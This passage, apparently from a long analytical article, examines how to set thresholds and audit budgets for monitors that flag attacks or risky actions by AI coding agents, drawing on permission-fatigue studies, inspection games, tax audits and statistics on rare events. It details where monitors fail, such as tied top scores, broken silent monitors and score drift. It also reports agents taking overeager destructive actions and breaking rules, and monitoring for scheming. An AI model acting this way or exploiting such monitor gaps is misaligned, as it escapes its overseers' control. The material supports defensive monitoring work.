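Before Claude Code had its two-stage permission checker, users decided whether to approve risky actions themselves, and some still do. They approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual commands.

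To measure how many dangerous commands people would stop, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no harm. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

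The testers would have added very little as a second check. They stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%), compared with 15% of those it caught, perhaps because the same commands were hard for both to recognise. Together, the testers and the classifier would have caught 89.6% overall.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been people who click quickly, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop.

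The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic used it to support making its own product the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment on code they had no stake in, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. Anthropic also doesn't say how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3%, as Claude Code's users do, their d′ would be about 0.8, slightly worse than the monitor in the running example. Without the real figure, we can't tell how much of the testers' poor recall comes from a bad threshold and how much from failing to recognise danger.

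Evidence from real use also favors the classifier but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose which system to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

People do much better when they know they are looking for threats. *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, from scalex.dev, describes a one-minute browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands. The average player caught two thirds of the threats, although players still got worse during the minute. An auditor's job is more like this game than like Anthropic's study, because the monitor has already flagged each action as suspicious. A $20 audit also allows far more time than most people give a permission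 request. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a trained auditor would catch, but it is better evidence that routine approvals shouldn't count as audits.

### Skill and thresholds among radiologists

When some auditors report many more attacks than others, a developer may want to give everyone the same threshold. Whether that helps depends on why the auditors differ. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) studies this problem using 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration.

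Radiologists there differ widely in how often they diagnose pneumonia. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raises the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Patients see whichever radiologist is available, so each radiologist sees roughly the same mix of cases, after adjusting for time and place. Chan and colleagues counted a miss when a patient went home without a diagnosis and came back with pneumonia within ten days.

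That makes it possible to separate skill from threshold. Radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more of it. If they were all equally skilled, they would share one ROC curve, and those who diagnosed more would miss less. Some of them must therefore be worse at telling pneumonia from other conditions.

Chan and colleagues then estimated each radiologist's skill and the weight each one gave to misses. On average, radiologists behaved as if a miss were 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. If all the radiologists were equally skilled, diagnosis rates would vary 39% less and miss rates 78% less. If they all weighed errors the same way, diagnosis rates would vary 29% less, but miss rates would vary almost as much as before.

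The normal model shows how a weaker reader can sensibly diagnose pneumonia in more patients and still miss more cases. Suppose 5.1% of patients have pneumonia, as Chan and colleagues estimate for those at risk of it, and a miss is 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. At the best threshold for each, a reader with a d′ of 3 diagnoses pneumonia in 7.6% of patients and misses it in 0.6%, while a reader with a d′ of 1.5 diagnoses it in 9.9% and misses it in 2.4%. The weaker reader is worse at telling patients with pneumonia from those without it, so avoiding misses takes more false alarms.

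If a hospital made the weaker reader also give a positive diagnosis in only 7.6% of cases, false alarms would fall but misses would rise, and total harm would increase by about 1%. Raising that reader's d′ from 1.5 to 2 would cut total harm by more than a quarter.

The simulations by Chan and colleagues gave a similar result. Giving all radiologists the best single threshold made outcomes slightly worse, though the loss was too small to distinguish from zero. Matching each radiologist's threshold to their skill improved outcomes only a little. Combining the judgements of two radiologists closed 35% of the gap between current results and perfect diagnosis. This figure is an upper limit because the simulation assumes that the two radiologists' errors are unrelated.

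This favours giving auditors training, better information about each action and second opinions, rather than a quota of alarms that they must all meet. AI support can also help the person making the final decision, as it did in the Swedish mammography trial.

But the radiologists' thresholds were already close to optimal for the costs that Chan and colleagues assumed. When they assumed very different costs, the radiologists' thresholds were far from optimal, and imposing a threshold helped more than improving skill. Auditors who have grown used to clearing everything may also have thresholds far from optimal, so a rule such as "escalate anything you can't explain" could help them a great deal, even if it doesn't improve their skill.

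## Attackers who respond to being watched

The calculations so far assume that the number of attacks stays the same whatever the developer does. That assumption works for cancer screening, because lowering the cut-off doesn't make tumours rarer. But someone thinking of misusing an AI system may consider the risk of getting caught. The base rate then depends partly on the monitor and the audits, so a threshold that suits the current rate of attacks may be wrong once attackers adjust to it.

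### An inspection game

Game theorists began studying this problem seriously in the early 1960s, for arms control. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspection game as a model in which an inspector, usually with limited resources, checks whether another party obeys rules it may want to break.

The simplest version has no monitor. The attacker gains g by attacking and incurs a larger penalty, P, if an audit catches the attack. An audit lowers the developer's payoff by c, and an unaudited attack does damage D. Each cell of the table lists the developer's payoff first.

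| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Audit** | −c, g − P | −c, 0 |
| **No audit** | −D, g | 0, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the developer and the attacker both act at random. If the developer never audited, the attacker would always attack, which would make auditing worthwhile. If the developer always audited, the attacker would never attack, and the audits would waste money. The attacker is indifferent between attacking and not attacking when the probability of an audit times the penalty P equals the gain g, so the developer audits with probability g/P. The developer is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when the attack rate times the damage D equals the cost c of an audit, so the attack rate is c/D.

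Now add a monitor with recall R and false positive rate F, and let the developer audit a share a of the actions it flags. An attacker's chance of getting caught is a × R, so the share that makes attackers indifferent is

a = g / (R × P).

A flag multiplies the odds of an attack by R/F. The developer is indifferent about auditing a flagged action when those odds reach c/(D − c), which gives

odds that an action is an attack = (F/R) × c/(D − c).

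Suppose each of the million daily actions in the running example is an opportunity to attack. An attack gains the attacker $5,000, and getting caught costs the attacker $100,000. An audit still costs $20 and prevents $1 million of damage if it catches an attack. The monitor flags 1% of benign actions.

| | Audits per day | Share of flags audited | Attacks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 50,000 | – | 20 |
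| Monitor with an AUC of 0.75 | 5,900 | 59% | 2.4 |
| Same monitor, penalty of $200,000 | 2,900 | 29% | 2.4 |
| Same monitor, audits at $10 | 5,900 | 59% | 1.2 |
| Monitor with an AUC of 0.85 | 2,600 | 26% | 1.0 |

Doubling the penalty halves the audit rate but does not change the attack rate. Halving the price of an audit halves the attack rate instead. As Rasmusen (2005) explains in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, each side's behaviour in a mixed-strategy equilibrium depends only on the other side's payoffs. A harsher penalty would deter attackers if the developer kept auditing at the same rate, but the developer responds by auditing less. Higher recall lowers both the audit rate and the attack rate.

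Avenhaus applies the game to ticket inspections in Munich. The model predicts that, in equilibrium, the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine, and that fines exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. Munich's figures roughly matched the first prediction, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors, and that passengers vary more than the model allows.

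### Committing to audits in advance

A shortfall in fines doesn't prove that inspections have failed, since inspectors would collect nothing if every passenger paid. In the running example, the developer does much better by deterring every attack. The equilibrium with 2.4 attacks a day costs $2.4 million a day. If the developer instead announces that it will audit just over 59% of flagged actions, and attackers believe it, they no longer gain by attacking. There are then no attacks, and the audits cost about $118,000 a day.

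Rasmusen shows the same advantage for a tax office. If the office and the taxpayers choose at the same time, some people cheat. If the office moves first but can only audit everyone or no one, it audits everyone, which stops the cheating but leaves the office no better off than before. If it can instead announce that it will audit a randomly chosen share of taxpayers, just large enough to deter cheating, it stops the cheating at a fraction of the cost.

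The promise is hard to keep because once attacks stop, every audit looks like a waste of $20. But if the developer cuts the audits, the attacks return. A long run without a catch is therefore a poor reason to reduce an audit budget that may be deterring attacks.

Commitment also changes the best threshold. The cheapest way to deter attackers is to audit every flag and raise the threshold until recall is just above g/P, which is 5% in the example. That takes about 4,700 audits a day and costs $94,000. Avenhaus reaches a similar answer for arms control, where the inspectorate announces a false alarm rate and does best with the lowest rate that still deters cheating. This calculation doesn't use the base rate, which determines the threshold under the likelihood-ratio rule.

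When the developer can deter attackers, a better monitor only reduces the cost of deterrence, so it is worth much less than it was against a fixed number of attacks. Improving the monitor's AUC to 0.85 lowers the number of audits needed for deterrence to about 930 a day, which saves $75,000. The same improvement was worth $1.1 million at a 1% budget with ten attacks a day, because it caught attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

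These figures assume perfect auditors. If auditors catch only half of the flagged attacks, recall has to be twice as high, and the 1% budget no longer deters anyone. Real attackers also differ in what they stand to gain or lose, so attacks would probably fall gradually as recall rises.

### The economics of intrusion detection

Companies that run fraud or intrusion detectors often choose the threshold as if attackers won't react. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2004), in *Configuration of Detection Software*, call this the decision theory approach and compare it with a game theory approach, which accounts for attackers' reactions. They find that the game theory approach costs firms less in most circumstances, because the decision theory approach frequently sets the detector's sensitivity too high or too low.

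Both errors can occur in the running example. With ten attacks a day, the likelihood-ratio rule prescribes 114,000 audits, although 4,700 would deter the attackers. With one attack a day, it prescribes about 150 audits and gives a recall of 0.4%. An attacker would then face an expected penalty of about $400 for a gain of $5,000, so attacks would become more common. A developer who kept updating the base rate and reapplying the rule could swing between too many audits and too few.

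However, decision theory costs the same or less if both sides choose at the same time and the two approaches give similar settings. It also requires only an estimate of how common fraud is, while game theory requires estimates of what attackers gain and lose, which Cavusoglu and Raghunathan acknowledge are harder to make. This advantage is smaller when attacks are rare, because their rate is also hard to estimate.

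*Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* disputes the contrast and argues that decision analysis can handle strategic opponents as well as game theory in many settings. For instance, a developer could keep the usual calculation but replace the fixed base rate with an estimate of how attacks would change at each threshold. With either method, the developer has to account for attackers' likely reaction when tuning the monitor, even with a better detector.

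A second line of work is about when a detector is worth having. In *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005) show that a detector has positive value only if its recall is high enough to deter hackers. Below that critical level, which depends on what hackers gain and lose, the detector can encourage them and leave the firm worse off.

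*Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) sets out an earlier version of the model, which helps explain how a detector can do harm. Suppose an attack in the running example gains $10,000 instead of $5,000. Deterrence now requires a 10% chance of getting caught, but the monitor flags only 8.5% of attacks at the 1% threshold. Attacking still pays even if the developer audits every flag, so the developer has to audit some unflagged actions too. Because an unflagged action is slightly less likely to be an attack, those audits are worthwhile only once attacks reach about 21.6 a day, compared with 20 without a monitor. The developer ends up no better off than without the monitor if audits prevent all the damage, and worse off if they miss some attacks or come too late to undo all the harm.

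The model assumes that a detector catches at least half of all intrusions, far more than this monitor catches. The reasoning still applies because it only requires that an attack be more likely when the monitor raises a flag than when it doesn't.

The 2005 paper also shows that a detector never has negative value if the firm configures it optimally. In the example, lowering the threshold to flag 1.27% of benign actions raises recall to 10%. This requires 2,700 more audits a day, which cost $54,000. Raising the AUC from 0.75 to 0.77 would achieve the same recall at the 1% budget. The better monitor is therefore worth at most $54,000 a day to a developer who can hire the auditors. If the developer can't hire them, this small improvement may determine whether the monitor deters anyone.

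For firms that already benefit from a detector, Cavusoglu and colleagues find that cutting the false positive rate by one percentage point adds more value than raising recall by one point. Axelsson also emphasizes false alarms, but for a different reason. Higher recall matters more to firms whose detectors are below the critical level. Cheaper or more effective audits also make a detector more valuable.

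### What tax audits show

Tax offices face the same choice between selecting audits better and doing more of them. Italian authorities audit only about 2% of sole proprietors' tax returns. In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues trained a model on about 162,000 past audits of these returns to predict how much evasion an audit would find, then tested it on another 40,000.

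The 10% of audits with the lowest predicted evasion found only 3.1% of all the evasion detected. Replacing them with audits of the same number of returns that the model ranked highly would have raised detected evasion by 39%, and the amount that taxpayers paid back on time by 29%. Battaglini and colleagues could check this because Italian authorities have five years to audit a return. The researchers chose the replacements from returns that the authorities had left unaudited for three years and audited later.

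The model explained only 13% of the variation in detected evasion. Simpler linear models explained 5% or 6% and would still have raised detected evasion by 31%, about four-fifths of the first model's improvement. These percentages may not apply to a monitor, because a few taxpayers hide very large sums, while every attack in the running example does the same damage.

The calculation also uses returns already filed, so it can't show how taxpayers would react to the new selection. Battaglini and colleagues note that deterrence might weaken among groups the model selects less often. When they allowed replacements only from the same income group, the gain in detected evasion fell from 39% to 18%.

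*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) used audits of randomly selected people in the US to track how much tax people pay after an audit. On average, each dollar spent on in-person audits initially brought in $2.17. The people audited also paid more tax for at least 14 years, and this extra tax was worth 3.2 times the initial revenue. An evaluation that counted only the initial revenue would miss about three-quarters of the total.

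Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied a random audit programme in the UK covering more than 53,000 returns. Reported tax rose for five years after an audit, but only among people whose audits had found errors. The researchers argue that the best explanation is that an audit gives the tax office information that makes later misreporting harder. Fear of another audit may therefore not be the main reason for the rise.

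The kind of audit matters too. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) compared self-employed Americans who had been audited with similar people who hadn't. Face-to-face audits that began before the next year's return was filed raised reported tax by an average of 42% over two years. Postal audits at the same stage lowered it by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second, though later postal audits raised it. A postal audit cost $564 on average and a face-to-face audit $6,418. In a separate survey, most people who had been through a postal audit said they had never been audited. A developer who replaces thorough audits with quick ones could similarly lose some deterrence.

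These studies are good evidence that audits have value beyond what they catch, but they don't directly test the inspection game. They measure specific deterrence, the effect of audits on those who have had one, while the game is about general deterrence, the effect on everyone who might face one. In the game, attackers already know the chance of an audit, so they should learn nothing from going through one.

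### Attacks that penalties don't prevent

A ban or a prosecution may deter a person who misuses an AI system. The system may not respond to penalties, so deterrence may not work against attacks that it starts on its own. Some attacks don't involve a choice to break a rule. For example, no penalty would have stopped the coding agents that broke rules they hadn't seen.

When penalties don't reduce the number of attacks, the earlier calculations with a fixed base rate still apply. A developer who wrongly counted on deterrence and set recall at 5% would catch only one of the twenty attacks that occur every two days. The net value would be about $0.41 million a day, compared with $1.73 million at the best threshold. A developer who wrongly assumed that deterrence would fail, and did 114,000 audits when 4,700 would have deterred people from attacking, would waste about $2.2 million a day.

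The mechanism that Advani and colleagues describe may carry over to AI systems better than deterrence does. When an audit uncovers an attack, the developer can learn which permission to remove or which rule to clarify. Making that change can prevent a repeat whether or not the system responds to penalties.

### Why some audits should be random

If attackers can choose when to act, their attacks are harder to catch than the average attack in a test, which makes small audit budgets in particular less effective. Auditing a random sample of all actions provides some protection, because an action's chance of selection doesn't depend on the monitor's score. If auditors check 0.1% of actions at random, they will catch 0.1% of attacks on average, even if the monitor scores those attacks as ordinary actions.

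In the running example, suppose the developer sets aside 1,000 of the 10,000 daily audits for random checks. The other 9,000 audits, of the highest-scoring actions, catch 0.79 attacks a day, compared with 0.85 when all 10,000 are used this way. The random audits catch another 0.009, so the developer loses about 0.05 catches a day, worth $50,000. Adding 1,000 random audits to the original 10,000 is cheaper if auditors are available. The added audits cost $20,000 a day and their catches are worth about $9,000, for a net cost of $11,000.

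Random audits on this scale are a weak deterrent. A 0.1% chance of getting caught deters only attackers who stand to lose more than 1,000 times what they gain. Matching the 5% chance in the inspection game would take 50,000 random audits a day and cost $1 million.

Random audits are useful mainly because they reveal what the monitor misses. If ten attacks a day always scored low, auditing only the highest-scoring actions would never find one, but 1,000 random audits a day would find one about every 100 days. That is slow, but the developer might otherwise never learn that such attacks exist. The developer can also use random samples to estimate how many attacks the monitor misses.

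In the Italian tax study, Battaglini and colleagues estimated that detected evasion would rise by 83%, instead of 39%, if the model could choose from all returns, including those that nobody had audited. But they call the 83% figure speculative, because no one knows what audits of those returns would have found. A model trained only on returns that people chose to audit may be wrong about the rest, and auditing a random sample of the rest would show how wrong it is.

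## Measuring error rates when attacks are rare

Random audits reveal the attacks a monitor misses, but slowly. In the running example, 1,000 audits a day would find one attack about every 100 days. Because there are millions of benign actions, a developer who changes the threshold or the monitor usually knows much more about the extra false alarms than about the extra attacks caught.

Anthropic's test of Claude Code's permission checker is typical in that it measured the false positive rate much more precisely than the miss rate. The 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate, based on 10,000 real actions, is about 0.3% to 0.5%, while the interval for the miss rate, based on 52 real overeager actions, is about 9% to 30%.

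### How many benign actions a threshold needs

If a developer who wants a false positive rate of at most 1% sets the monitor's threshold so that 1% of a sample of benign actions scores above it, the true rate will exceed the limit about half the time, because the highest scores in a sample depend heavily on luck. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, demonstrated this with 1,000 simulated data sets and a limit of 5%. Only about half of the thresholds met the limit, and cross-validation did no better. With a sample of 1,000 benign actions and a 1% limit, there is a one in 20 chance that the true rate is above about 1.7%. If the monitor scores a million benign actions a day, a rate of 1.7% would send auditors 17,000 of them instead of 10,000.

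Tong and colleagues' solution is to pick a stricter threshold from the ranked benign scores. The strictest choice is to flag only actions that score higher than everything in the sample. That breaks the limit α only if all n sampled actions happened to come from the lower-scoring share 1 − α, which has a probability of (1 − α)ⁿ. To be 95% sure of staying within the limit, the developer needs

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

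To be 95% confident that a threshold taken from a sample of benign actions keeps the false positive rate below 5%, the sample must contain at least 59 actions. The minimum is 299 for a 1% limit and 2,995 for 0.1%.

With a larger sample, the developer can leave some benign scores above the threshold. If m of them are above it, the chance of breaking the limit is at most the chance that a binomial count with n trials and probability α is m or less. The developer uses the largest m that keeps this bound at or below 5%. The table shows the method applied to the running example's monitor with a 1% limit.

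| Benign actions in the sample | Sample scores allowed above the threshold | Average true false positive rate | Recall at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 5.2% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 7.5% |
| 100,000 | 948 | 0.95% | 8.2% |

The minimum sample gives the promised assurance, but the threshold must be set so conservatively that the monitor loses more than half of its 8.5% recall.

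Pramod and colleagues set thresholds on just 58 benign conversations, aiming for a false positive rate of 10%. On 525 other benign conversations, the false positive rates for a dozen combinations of monitor and model ranged from 1.3% to 13%. The monitor with the 1.3% rate caught 54% of harmful conversations, but it could have caught 86% with a threshold that kept its false positive rate within 10%.

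A developer whose monitor is already deployed can avoid most of this loss. One day of traffic in the running example supplies a million scores, which don't need labels. The ten attacks among them can account for at most ten of the 10,000 highest scores, so they barely change the score that marks the top 1%. Small samples are mainly a problem before launch, or for systems that take few actions.

The method also assumes that future benign actions are independent draws from the same distribution as the sample, a limitation that Tong and colleagues acknowledge. Actions from one session tend to resemble each other, so 299 actions from ten sessions provide much less evidence than 299 from different sessions.

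### How many attacks it takes to compare monitors

Suppose a developer wants to confirm that a new monitor raises recall from 8.5% to 19.5% at a 1% budget, the gain expected when AUC improves from 0.75 to 0.85. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 155 attacks for each monitor, or 310 in all. Testing both monitors on the same attacks requires fewer, because both then face the same mix of easy and hard attacks. About 70 attacks are enough if the new monitor catches everything the old one does, and about 120 if the two monitors' scores for attacks have a correlation of 0.5.

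Small improvements are much harder to confirm. To confirm a rise from 8.5% to 10%, which an AUC of 0.77 would produce, the developer would need about 5,900 attacks for each monitor if it tested the two separately.

Finding 120 attacks through random audits would take 12 million audits and cost $240 million. But the developer doesn't have to find every attack to compare two monitors. Both monitors can score the same traffic, and auditors can check the top-scoring 1% from each. Attacks that both monitors miss don't affect the comparison, because they count equally against both. The paired Dutch trial compared two stool tests in the same way.

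At ten attacks a day, 120 attacks occur in 12 days. The old monitor would catch about 10 of them and the new one about 23. The second set of audits costs at most $200,000 a day, and catching the attacks that only the new monitor finds would be worth about $1.5 million a day, so the test more than pays for itself. However, it measures only the ratio of the two monitors' recalls, and a ratio of 2.3 could mean a rise from 8.5% to 19.5% or from 35% to 80%.

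A developer can test a lower threshold in a similar way, by auditing the next 10,000 actions on the list each day and counting the catches. These audits break even at 0.2 catches a day, and in the running example they would catch about 0.5. Over 30 days, auditors would catch about 15 attacks, compared with the six needed to break even. That difference is usually enough to show that the extra audits are worthwhile. The developer doesn't need to estimate recall or the base rate to run this trial.

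If attacks came once a month instead of ten times a day, comparing the monitors would take ten years. A developer in that position has to create attacks for testing.

### What synthetic attacks add

Synthetic attacks are quick to generate. Pramod and colleagues estimate that generating their benchmark of about 6,200 conversations took 8 to 11 hours on one high-end graphics processor. By contrast, Anthropic explains that its set of real overeager actions is small because, for each one, the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it.

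Anthropic tested the checker on 1,000 synthetic data leaks, so the 95% interval for its miss rate on those is about 4% to 7%. The interval for the real overeager actions is much wider and doesn't overlap with this one. More synthetic leaks would make the estimate for leaks more precise, but they wouldn't help estimate how often the checker misses an overeager deletion. An average miss rate over both kinds would depend on how many of each the testers included.

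The real cases are also a biased sample, because Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set leaves out actions that nobody noticed, and the checker may miss those more often.

Synthetic attacks can also contain clues that real ones lack. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, one language model wrote the agents' messages and made up the results of their tool calls. For part of the benchmark, the researchers showed the model the harmful goal, so it might have made the harmful conversations look suspicious in ways that real ones wouldn't. When they regenerated 50 harmful conversations without showing it the goal, their monitor flagged 40, compared with 42 of the originals. This suggests that showing the model the goal made little difference to detection, but the researchers acknowledge that other clues may remain.

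Developers also tend to write attacks they have already thought of. This may partly explain why OpenAI's checker did so much better on the company's own cases than on those of Yang and colleagues. Synthetic attacks are therefore more useful for finding the kinds of attack a monitor can't recognise than for estimating its overall recall.

### When many actions share the top score

A developer can't find a suitable threshold, even with a large sample, if the monitor's saturation floor (the share of benign actions that get its top score) is above the audit budget.

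Pramod and colleagues tried 14 sets of instructions for a monitor that looks for misuse by the user. Twelve had an AUC above 0.90, but two of those had no threshold that fit a 10% budget. One of the two, with an AUC of 0.907, gave its top score to 15% of benign conversations. At a 2% budget, the three main monitors had no usable threshold in five of six tests.

Ties below the top score can also leave part or all of a budget unused. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave whole-number scores from 1 to 10. In one monitor using it, a threshold of 9 flagged 13.7% of benign conversations, which exceeded the 10% budget. A threshold of 10 flagged none, so the developer couldn't use any of the budget, and recall was only 55% although the AUC was 0.945. Under the same instructions, nine other models had recalls of 88% to 98% within the budget.

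The AUC hides this problem because it counts a tie as half a win and gives small budgets very little weight. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove an exact version of the second point. If π is the base rate and auditors break ties at random, then

average recall over all budgets from 0 to 100% = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC.

When attacks are rare, the right side is almost exactly the AUC. Budgets below 1% therefore get only a hundredth of the total weight, the same as budgets between 79% and 80%.

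For example, suppose 40% of attacks and 3% of benign actions share the top score. Auditors with a 1% budget who check a third of these actions at random will catch about 13% of all attacks. If finer scores ranked the attacks above the benign actions in this group, the same auditors would catch 40%, but the AUC would rise by only 0.006.

Gulati and Wunder found a similar mismatch in practice. They asked language models whether their own answers to maths problems were correct, then ranked the answers either by the probability the model gave to "yes" or by the score of a probe that read the model's internal activity. In one test, the difference in AUC between the two rankings was not statistically significant. But when reviewers could check only 5% of the answers, they found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors with the probe's ranking.

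Choosing at random among tied actions lets a developer meet any budget. This is the standard solution in statistics. According to *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems*, to detect the most for a given limit on false alarms, a rule should flag cases exactly at the threshold with a fixed probability. But random choice does not separate attacks from the benign actions they are tied with.

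Finer scores can let a monitor reach lower false positive rates. Pramod and colleagues averaged five scores for each message, which turned steps of 1 into steps of 0.2. A developer can also use the model's probability of answering "yes" as the score, instead of the answer itself. In *Monitoring Untrusted Cyber-Offense Agents*, Chally and Jenish (2026) cut one monitor's lowest reachable false positive rate from 14.7% to 1.3% by removing numerical examples from its instructions and using a scale of 0 to 100.

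Asking the monitor to reason before it scores seems a poor solution. In Pramod and colleagues' tests on misuse by users, it made the output 38 to 113 times as long but never produced a usable threshold where there had been none. A finer scale also can't help a monitor that reacts to the wrong thing. For example, averaging did not help the monitor that judged a conversation's intent instead of the agent's action.

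### What a silent monitor shows

In March 2026, OpenAI published results from five months of monitoring its coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that the monitoring covered tens of millions of internal sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. No real session triggered the highest level, which is meant for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

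If a monitor has recall R and catches or misses each attack independently, the chance that it flags none of m attacks is (1 − R)ᵐ. This chance falls below one in 20 at two attacks if recall is 90%, at five if it is 50%, and at 34 if it is 8.5%, as in the running example. Seeing no flags is therefore strong evidence against that many attacks or more. If the monitor can't recognise a certain kind of attack at all, seeing no flags is no evidence about that kind, however many sessions it has checked.

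OpenAI's monitor gave no alerts at its highest severity level in at least ten million sessions, so the rate of such alerts is probably below three in ten million. Estimating the rate of attacks would also require knowing the monitor's recall, which these counts don't measure.

A thousand moderate alerts in tens of millions of sessions is less than one in 10,000, so the threshold must be very strict. In the normal model, a monitor that flags so few benign sessions needs a d′ of about 3.7 to catch half of the attacks. A very capable monitor might achieve that, but the example monitor, with a d′ of 0.95, would catch about 0.3% of attacks.

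Better evidence comes from cases that people found without the monitor's help. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately, as well as others they might have missed. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. Flagging ten out of ten, for example, would be consistent with a recall as low as 74%. Incidents that employees notice are also probably easier for a monitor to spot than those they overlook.

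A monitor can also be silent because it is broken. Pramod and colleagues found that one model, with its default settings, used up its whole output allowance on reasoning before it reached a score. Their software recorded each missing score as the lowest possible, and the AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500. In deployment, such a monitor would raise no alerts, and the system it monitors might appear very safe. The researchers suggest a free check: count how many different scores the monitor produces. Here the count had dropped from 303 to 10. A developer can also regularly send known test attacks through the monitor and check that alerts arrive.

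### Resetting the threshold or retraining the monitor

Error rates measured last month may no longer hold after the developer updates a model, adds a tool or gives the system a new kind of work. Medical researchers call such changes data shift. *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* (Qiu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes two forms. If the mix of patients changes but the same test results still imply the same risk, only the cut-off is wrong. If the same results now imply a different risk, the risk model itself is wrong.

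The difference determines whether a new threshold is enough for a monitor. The table shows what happens in the running example if scores shift by 0.2 standard deviations and the developer then resets the threshold to flag 1% of actions.

| Change in scores | Flags per day before the reset | Recall after the reset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 8.5% |
| Benign and attack scores both rise | 16,800 | 8.5% |
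| Only benign scores rise | 16,800 | 5.8% |
| Only attack scores fall | 10,000 | 5.8% |

Staff can tell from the number of flags within a day that benign scores have moved, much as weekly referral figures showed that the cut-off in the Dutch screening programme was unsuitable. Resetting the threshold costs almost nothing, because the monitor has already scored the new traffic. Even if auditors first had to confirm that a sample of 299 actions was benign, the check would cost about $6,000.

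A fall in recall is much harder to see. If only attack scores fall, the number of flags stays the same and the number of attacks caught per day drops from 0.85 to 0.58. To detect that drop reliably, the developer would need data from before and after the change, with about 1,400 attacks, or 140 days of traffic, in each period. Even then, the drop might only mean that there were fewer attacks.

Qiu and colleagues show how to adjust both the risk model and the cut-off without labelled cases from the new population. Their method combines the old labelled data with a small unlabelled sample from the new population and that population's known base rate. It assumes that the link between test results and risk has changed only through a constant shift in baseline risk, an assumption that can't be confirmed from the unlabelled sample. The method is poorly suited to monitoring because the base rate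 is usually unknown.

A more practical check is to keep a fixed set of known attacks and score it again after each update to the monitor. If those attacks still rank as high as before relative to current benign work, a new threshold should be enough. If they rank lower, no threshold will restore the monitor's earlier ability to tell attacks from benign work. The probes in Gulati and Wunder's study had this problem. Their AUC was lower for every model when they were trained on one set of maths problems and tested on another. The tests also differed in some technical settings, so the change of problems may not explain the whole drop. Gulati and Wunder recommend validating the scores again after any change to the model, the data or the procedure.

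Retraining the monitor costs far more than resetting its threshold, because the developer needs new examples of attacks and then has to show that the retrained monitor is better. In the running example, restoring recall from 5.8% to 8.5% would be worth about $270,000 a day. The developer should therefore reset the threshold as soon as the number of flags jumps, and use the stored attacks to decide whether to also retrain.
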